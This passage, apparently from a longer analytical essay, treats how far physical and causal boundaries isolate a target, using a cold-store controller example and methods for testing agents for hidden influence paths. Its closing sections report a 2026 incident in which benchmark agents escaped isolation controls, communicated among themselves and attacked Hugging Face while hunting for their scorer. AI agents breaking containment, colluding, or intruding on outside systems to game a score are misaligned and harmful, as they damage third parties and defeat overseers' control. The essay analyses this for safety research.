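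The second part is the statistical claim that tiny differences in force are very unlikely to change an object's rough behaviour. The laws of motion alone do not imply this, because they allow a boulder to hover in mid-air if enough air molecules happen to strike it from below. We also need either laws that involve chance or a probability distribution over the starting conditions of the universe that makes such coincidences very improbable. In Elga's view, Russell could not reconcile causation with physics because he considered only the laws of motion.

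We can test the second part on the air in the cold store. A cubic centimetre contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules. If their energies vary independently around an average set by the surroundings, the temperature of that cubic centimetre typically fluctuates by about 0.00000004 degrees. The probability of a 3-degree fluctuation is one in a number with about a quadrillion digits. The lorry can change the path of every molecule in the store without making such a fluctuation any more likely.

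Bricmont explains this kind of stability by counting arrangements. In 100 tosses of a coin, there are about 400,000 times as many ways to get 50 heads as to get 25, and in 1,000 tosses, about 10⁵⁷ times as many ways to get 500 as 250. Similarly, almost all arrangements of the molecules in a gas that has settled down give the same temperature and density. He also rejects the complaint that this makes a gas's large-scale behaviour subjective, because the molecules determine the temperature whether or not anyone measures it.

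### Systems that magnify small influences

Some objects do respond to tiny forces. Elga divides most of those we meet into two groups. One group, which he calls *detector-like*, is sensitive to only a few kinds of distant influence. A light detector may register a single photon, and a seismometer may pick up faint vibrations in the ground, but they respond to almost nothing else. For a detector, we only have to add an arrow or two to the causal graph.

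The other group is sensitive to so many influences that we do best to treat its members as random. Elga's example is a speck of dust in a sealed glass container, connected to a device that every ten minutes whistles if the speck last moved left and beeps if it last moved right. Moving a one-pound rock on the Moon by a foot would soon change the sequence of sounds completely. Yet the chance of a beep stays at a half, so distant events don't change the probability we should use.

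Elga tests this by imagining a gambler who bets on the next sound several minutes ahead. She might bet on a beep whenever the last sound was a beep, or whenever the euro has risen against the dollar. To win more often than she loses, she would need to observe some condition that is followed by a beep more than half the time. If the world is deterministic, the exact state of all the relevant matter determines the next sound, but no human could measure it.

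The philosopher Michael Strevens explains why the chance is a half. Suppose we paint a dartboard in very narrow alternating black and white stripes. About half the darts will land on black if the players are not accurate enough to aim at a stripe. For example, if there are 100 stripes of each colour and the density of darts rises steadily from zero at the left edge to its maximum at the right, the black stripes receive between 49.7 and 50.3 percent of the darts. With only two stripes, the left one would receive 25 percent. When the stripes are narrow, a small change in a dart's path can change the colour it lands on, but it barely affects the proportion of darts that land on black.

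This argument applies only to agents that can observe and control about as much as we can. Elga describes gamblers in the 1970s who measured the speeds of roulette wheels and balls to predict roughly where the ball would land. The wheels were effectively random for most casino visitors but not for these gamblers. The same object can therefore be isolated for one agent and not for another.

We can ignore what happens on the other side of the Earth only if we also assume that nothing as extreme as a supernova will occur there, since that would affect the rock within a second. This background assumption becomes less safe as the time horizon gets longer.

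In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau goes further than Elga by making statistical independence part of what causation is. He holds that causation exists only at the large scale, where events follow patterns subject to random microscopic influences, and that the independence of those influences makes the patterns causal.

### What survives over long distances

Elga explains why we can ignore most distant details. John Wentworth's *telephone theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line, describes the information that can still get through. Let M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on be a sequence of boundaries between a distant event and the target, such that each boundary screens off everything before it from everything after it. Information about M₀ cannot increase along the sequence:

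I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).

Since the information never falls below zero, it must level off. Once it has, Mₙ₊₁ is as informative about M₀ as Mₙ was, so both must give the same probabilities for M₀. Those probabilities are a quantity that passes from boundary to boundary unchanged. Wentworth concludes that, in the limit of a long sequence, only information in such conserved quantities survives.

For example, suppose each player passes on two bits, always copying the first correctly but reversing the second with probability 0.1. After 20 players, the first bit is intact, but the second matches its original value with a probability of only 0.506. The theorem doesn't specify how fast information disappears. If the players reversed the second bit only once in a million times, it would take hundreds of thousands of players to lose most of the information in it.

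Suppose someone releases a puff of hot gas into one corner of a sealed, insulated tank, and we observe the tank once an hour with ordinary instruments. At first we can tell which corner the puff entered, but eventually we can tell only how much energy and gas it added. A controller in the room next door can therefore predict how much the tank will warm that room by using the tank's temperature and ignoring the puff's history.

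The theorem applies here because our instruments have limited precision. In a perfectly isolated classical gas, the exact state at any later time would still determine where the puff entered, so no information would be lost. We must also assume that the readings at least approximately screen off the past. A concrete base that stored heat would break this assumption.

In their work on *natural latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell ask which summary of a system we should use. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the system. A variable Λ is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and if either part alone gives as much information about Λ as both together.

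When the air in a store has settled to a uniform temperature and pressure, someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the speeds of the molecules in one cubic centimetre by measuring the speeds in a separate one. Either cubic centimetre is also enough to work out the temperature to within about 0.00000004 degrees. Temperature therefore comes very close to meeting both conditions.

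Wentworth and Lorell proved that any other variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent must contain the information in Λ. The reason is easiest to see if each part determines Λ exactly. Suppose Λ could still take two values once we know a different summary, S. We could learn the correct value from X₁, and this would change our probabilities for X₂, since X₂ determines the same value. X₁ and X₂ would therefore not be independent given S. They also proved that the result holds approximately when the conditions do. But while warm air is still drifting in from an open door, the two cubes have different temperatures, and we need more than one number to summarize the air.

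Both results concern information. For control, we can use the philosopher James Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance*. Suppose changing a coarse variable X would change an effect E. Finer variables Y are irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if no intervention on Y that leaves X unchanged would change E. For example, if someone reversed the velocity of every molecule in the store, the temperature and the thermometer reading would stay the same.

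The coarse variable has to suit the goal. The store's average air temperature doesn't determine whether the milk is safe, because someone could warm the corner with the milk and cool the rest without changing the average. We need the temperature of the air around the milk instead.

### Four targets and three horizons

How much isolation a target needs depends on its precision and its horizon:

| Target | Interface | Main outside threats | Precision required |
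|---|---|---|---|
| The answer a computer gave at noon | The computer's inputs, power and hardware until noon | None after noon | The exact answer |
| A crystal in a sealed case | The surface of the crystal | Impact, heat, corrosion | The crystal stays in one piece |
| The temperature of a room | Walls, door, power supply and equipment | Weather, power cuts | A range of 6 degrees |
| A monument to be preserved indefinitely | The ground, the air and the people who can reach it | Erosion, war, ice sheets, eruptions | Its shape stays recognizable |

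Once noon has passed, nothing can change what the computer's answer was, so the length of the horizon makes no difference. A stored copy of the answer is a separate target and does need protection. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), a study of Google's servers by Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, found that more than 8 percent of memory modules had at least one error in a year. The copy would probably be safe for an hour. Over a year, error-correcting codes could repair most of the damage. Over a million years, someone would have to keep moving the copy to new machines.

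A crystal can last a very long time without help. Geologists have dated zircon crystals from Western Australia to about 4.4 billion years ago, though these are only the ones that survived, so they don't show what fraction of crystals lasts that long. If the target were the exact position of every atom in the crystal, heat entering through the surface would disturb those positions in a tiny fraction of a second, and a better protective case would not prevent this for long.

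As we saw, the cold store can go one hour without power when its wall is at 25 degrees, but not two. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American electricity customer had about five and a half hours of power cuts in 2022, so over a year the store may well need a backup supply. Over a million years, someone would have to replace the building many times.

Protecting the monument for an hour or a year may require only a fence, but over a million years, very rare events become likely. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimated that the largest class of volcanic eruption occurs about once every 17,000 years, with an uncertainty range of 5,200 to 48,000. At that rate, there would be about 59 in a million years. Most would be too far away to destroy any particular monument. If one in 59 did, the yearly risk from eruptions of this size would be about one in a million.

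If the probability of loss is h each year and the years are independent, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, or about e⁻ʰⁿ when h is small.

| Chance of loss in a year | Chance of loss in an hour | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 870,000 | Less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 150 million | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 8.8 billion | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 880 billion | 0.99 |

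A risk that makes almost no difference over a year can therefore decide the result over a million years. Preserving something for ever is harder still, because if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed amount, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero. To keep that chance above zero, the yearly risks have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. For example, if the risk is 0.01 in the first year and halves each year after that, the monument has about a 0.98 chance of lasting for ever.

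Copies can reduce the yearly risk. If three copies each have an independent 0.01 chance of loss in a year, and someone replaces lost copies every January, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But losses in the same valley are not independent, because one eruption could destroy every copy there. An agent that wants its monument to last therefore has a reason to put copies far apart, which requires acting beyond the original site.

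### From imperfect isolation to a reason to act

The gas calculations support the claim that no physical target is perfectly isolated, at least if we describe it in enough detail. The claim that every target gives an optimizer a reason to act on the wider world is much stronger. To support it, we also have to show that the outside influence changes something the goal depends on before the horizon ends. The lorry's gravity changes the paths of the molecules, but the cold store's goal depends only on their temperature. No later event can change the answer the computer gave at noon.

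The agent must also know how to change the influence in a way that helps. Suppose an agent scores 1 if Elga's dust-speck device beeps at noon and 0 if it whistles. Moving a rock on the Moon this morning could change the sound, but an agent that can't predict the effect has a 0.5 chance of a beep wherever it puts the rock. If an agent could calculate the result for each of ten positions, and the results were independent, its chance of finding one that led to a beep would be 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.999. Being able to move the rock would therefore raise its expected score by almost 0.5, but only if it could predict the results.

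Even an agent that could predict every molecule would gain almost nothing by preventing random fluctuations of 3 degrees in the cold store, because they practically never happen. For a goal like this, better measurements would not give the agent a reason to rearrange the Moon.

Large-scale threats are different because agents can often tell which actions would reduce them. A controller could reinforce a power line, or a monument's guardian could move a copy away from a volcano. Either should act only if the gain exceeds the penalty or risk of acting. The agent's own supplies count as part of the target's protection. For the cold store's one-day goal, the volcano adds a risk of less than one in six million, even if every eruption of the largest class would destroy the store. If the guardian has to preserve the monument forever, the same volcano is a serious threat, and so is any other danger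 whose yearly risk doesn't shrink towards zero.

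## Testing whether the boundary survives an agent that searches for ways through

Volcanoes and power cuts are on the list of threats because people already know about them, but an agent that searches through its possible actions may find a route to the outside that nobody has listed. The tests for information and control all start from a graph of what the agent can do, so their results can change when the agent discovers another action it can take.

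### An action missing from the graph

Suppose the cold store's controller has a wall sensor and, according to its designer's graph, two settings, low and high. The ice rink next door runs its chiller on 70 percent of days, whatever the weather. The graph has no arrow from the chiller to the store, so the chiller is irrelevant by every test.

The designer has forgotten the dial's third setting, which cools the store with water from the rink at a cost of 0.02. On a hot day, this keeps the store in range only if the chiller is running. Adding the setting to the graph adds an arrow from the chiller to the store.

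| Settings in the graph | Best expected utility | Value of knowing whether the chiller is running | Value of making it run every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, high and rink water | 0.96 | 0.025 | 0.036 |

The third setting doesn't raise the controller's best expected utility by itself. On a hot day, rink water gives 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68, and high cooling gives 0.8. But if the controller could see that the chiller was running, it would choose rink water and get 0.98.

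So far the controller can't affect the chiller, so it has no instrumental control incentive on it. If the controller finds that a message to the rink will switch the chiller on, the graph gains a path from its decision through the chiller to utility. On a hot day, sending that message is worth up to 0.98 − 0.8 = 0.18.

A controller that can't see the chiller never chooses rink water, so its records show no connection between the chiller and the store, however many years they cover. Infiltration from the chiller is zero by Critch's measure. The chiller and the store are independent under every policy that uses only low and high cooling, but not under one that uses rink water on hot days. A claim that a boundary screens off the outside is therefore incomplete until we say which policies it covers.

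### Why records are not enough

Work on Friston's free-energy principle shows a similar mismatch between statistics and causes. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that the theory's intuitions about Markov blankets are causal, while its formal definition is purely statistical. Even if every causal path between inside and outside goes through the boundary, noise travelling along those paths can leave the two sides correlated. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) also questions the assumption that two sides with no direct connections are independent given the boundary. Correlation is therefore an unreliable test for gaps in the boundary, because it can appear when there is no gap and, as in the ice rink example, be absent when there is one.

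*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a simple case in which a blue agent and a red agent in a corridor always step left or right together. Either could be copying the other, and observation alone can't show which, because both explanations predict the same observations.

To find out, we have to move one of them ourselves. Suppose we think at first that the two explanations are equally likely, and we toss a coin each time to decide which way to push the red agent. If blue copies red, blue will always go the same way, but if red copies blue, blue will match our push only half the time. If blue matches five pushes in a row, the probability that blue is the copier is 32/33, or about 0.97.

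### Changing the outside and watching the policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of experiment into a general method. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A variable's *mechanism* is the rule for how it depends on its direct causes. The method is to change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see whether the system's decision rule changes.

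In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse does best to choose right, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.7. If researchers usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will choose left. It will also choose left if they keep the original cheese probabilities but make the floor so slippery that it goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time.

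In a further experiment, the mouse stops adapting to the ice when finding cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The system must have a chance to learn about each change. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep following its old rule, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Most trained AI systems are like the thermostat in this respect, so testing one usually means retraining it under each change.

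We can use the method to look for the missing arrow in the cold store. Suppose an engineer sets the rink's chiller to run on 90 percent of days and retrains the controller. Rink water now gives 0.88 on a hot day, so the controller switches from high cooling to rink water. The chiller is irrelevant in the designer's graph, so this change in behaviour shows the graph is wrong.

A smaller change would not have revealed the problem, because the controller switches only if the chiller runs on more than 82 percent of days. Engineers should therefore test extreme changes as well as likely ones.

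Richens and Everitt tested a related method in simulations of small, randomly generated environments. They intervened on two hidden variables and inferred the causal structure from the agent's decisions alone, with high accuracy even when the agents made fairly large mistakes. But they knew which variables to change, whereas an engineer who has never thought of the ice rink won't know to test its chiller.

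Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the agent's real goal is missing from the model, the method will label the causes of that goal as the goal.

Kenton and colleagues used their method to re-examine the redesigned recommender from Everitt and colleagues. The incentive to influence opinions can return if the click predictions come from past user data, because how people react to posts then shapes the predictions. The original diagram looks the same whether or not this happens. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a diagram reliably reveals incentives only if no other mechanism affects the mechanisms of its non-decision variables.

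The analysis can also go wrong if we treat only part of a system as the agent. In one common design for AI systems, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses actions based on those predictions. If we treat only the critic as an agent, its goal is to predict accurately, and the graphical test finds no incentive to influence the reward, even though the actor and critic together do try to influence it.

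### Offering the outside at a price

We can also test the boundary by offering the agent some control over the outside and varying what it must give up in return. Suppose we add a button that guarantees the chiller will run today. On a hot day, a controller that knows only about low and high cooling should give up nothing to use the button, while one that has discovered the rink water should give up as much as 0.18. If the controller gives up anything for control that is worthless according to its designer's graph, the graph is probably missing a path.

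Pressing the button has to carry a penalty, because a controller with no use for the chiller might otherwise press it anyway. Kenton and colleagues deal with such ties by assuming that an agent always chooses between equally good policies in a fixed order, but real agents may not. A refusal is also weak evidence if the agent doesn't believe the button works, or if it suspects a test and wants to pass.

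### Testing again after more search

An agent can pass all these tests because it has not yet found an action that gets through the boundary. Suppose the controller must enter the right five-digit code to get rink water, and it tries codes at random. It has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the code within 100 tries and about a 63 percent chance within 100,000. If many controllers search and share what they find, only one of them has to find the code.

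We therefore have to repeat the tests after the agent has had more training, more attempts or better search methods. If its behaviour begins to depend on the chiller, we should redraw the graph and recalculate the agent's incentives. If nothing changes, we have learned only that the agent did not find a way through with this amount of search.

### People who interfere on purpose

Other agents may also search for a way through the boundary from outside. Heat from a distant fire weakens as it spreads, but someone on another continent who logs in to the controller can turn off the cooling as easily as someone next door. The decay bounds still hold if we measure distance by the number of links in the graph, but the login puts this person only a few links away.

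Past accidents are a poor guide to this risk. If the login needs a six-digit code, a stranger who types six digits by mistake has a one in a million chance of getting in, while an attacker who can try every code is certain to. The attacker can also wait for a hot day, or choose a store full of vaccines instead of one full of milk.

A controller facing such a person may gain from knowing their plans or influencing them, wherever they are. It would gain less if the login allowed only three attempts, just as the awning reduced what it could gain by changing the weather.

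Outsiders may also respond to the agent's general policy. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents whose choices affect each other's utility. The first agent's decision has no path to its own utility, but its decision rule can still affect that utility by changing the second agent's rule.

For example, the cold store's compressor blows warm air into the alley, which we treated earlier as a side effect the controller had no reason to avoid. Suppose a café owner in the alley decides each morning, before the compressor starts, whether to block its air intake, which would make the store fail. Nothing the controller does today can change her decision. But if she blocks the intake because the compressor usually spoils her customers' lunch, the controller would do better with a different rule. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around this kind of influence, and leave open which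 agents would learn to do so.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent must break into one program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

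OpenAI allowed two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate the behavior of agents it had meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

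The assigned task concerned only one program and one flag, but success was measured by an automated scorer whose result could depend on software and records outside that program. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. An agent given one of these tasks could gain nothing by the intended route, so any other route to a passing score could be worth the task's full score. Similarly, a broken cooler in the cold store made influencing the weather more valuable.

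The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weakness, but they believed the scorer would read their records and fail them for it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, many of them searched for information about the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face seemed to Wijk and colleagues to be mainly part of this search, more than an attempt to steal answers.

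The agents' model of the evaluation included the check on their records, which an accurate graph would have left out. This gave them a reason to look for information outside the boundary. To predict whether an agent will respect a boundary, we therefore need to know both how its success will be measured and how it believes its success will be measured.

### What one incident cannot show

The incident does not show whether the agents' goals were local. An agent that cared only about its own score could have looked outside for information it believed could help it pass, but other motives could also explain the behavior. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, and could give each agent several motives. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details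 more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

Some agents also put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, which may be evidence against a purely local goal. However, some of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing. In that position, an agent that cared only about its own score would have been indifferent to whether it helped. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might also explain their behaviour, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

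We also can't tell whether a better-isolated scorer would have prevented the attack. Better isolation might have removed one incentive but left any motive to help other agents. It might also have made no difference to agents that still believed they could reach the scorer, since they had already acted on a false belief about how it worked.

The number of agents does not settle these questions either, because their decisions were not 700 independent observations. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of the same model, and they read one another's messages.

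A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly give copies of the same model possible or impossible tasks, and independently vary whether the scorer was within reach, whether the agents knew how it worked, and whether they could communicate. If agents still tried to get out when they worked alone and knew that nothing outside could affect their scores, the score would not explain their behaviour. If they stopped trying but started again when they could communicate, that would suggest that the other agents had given them a reason to look outside.
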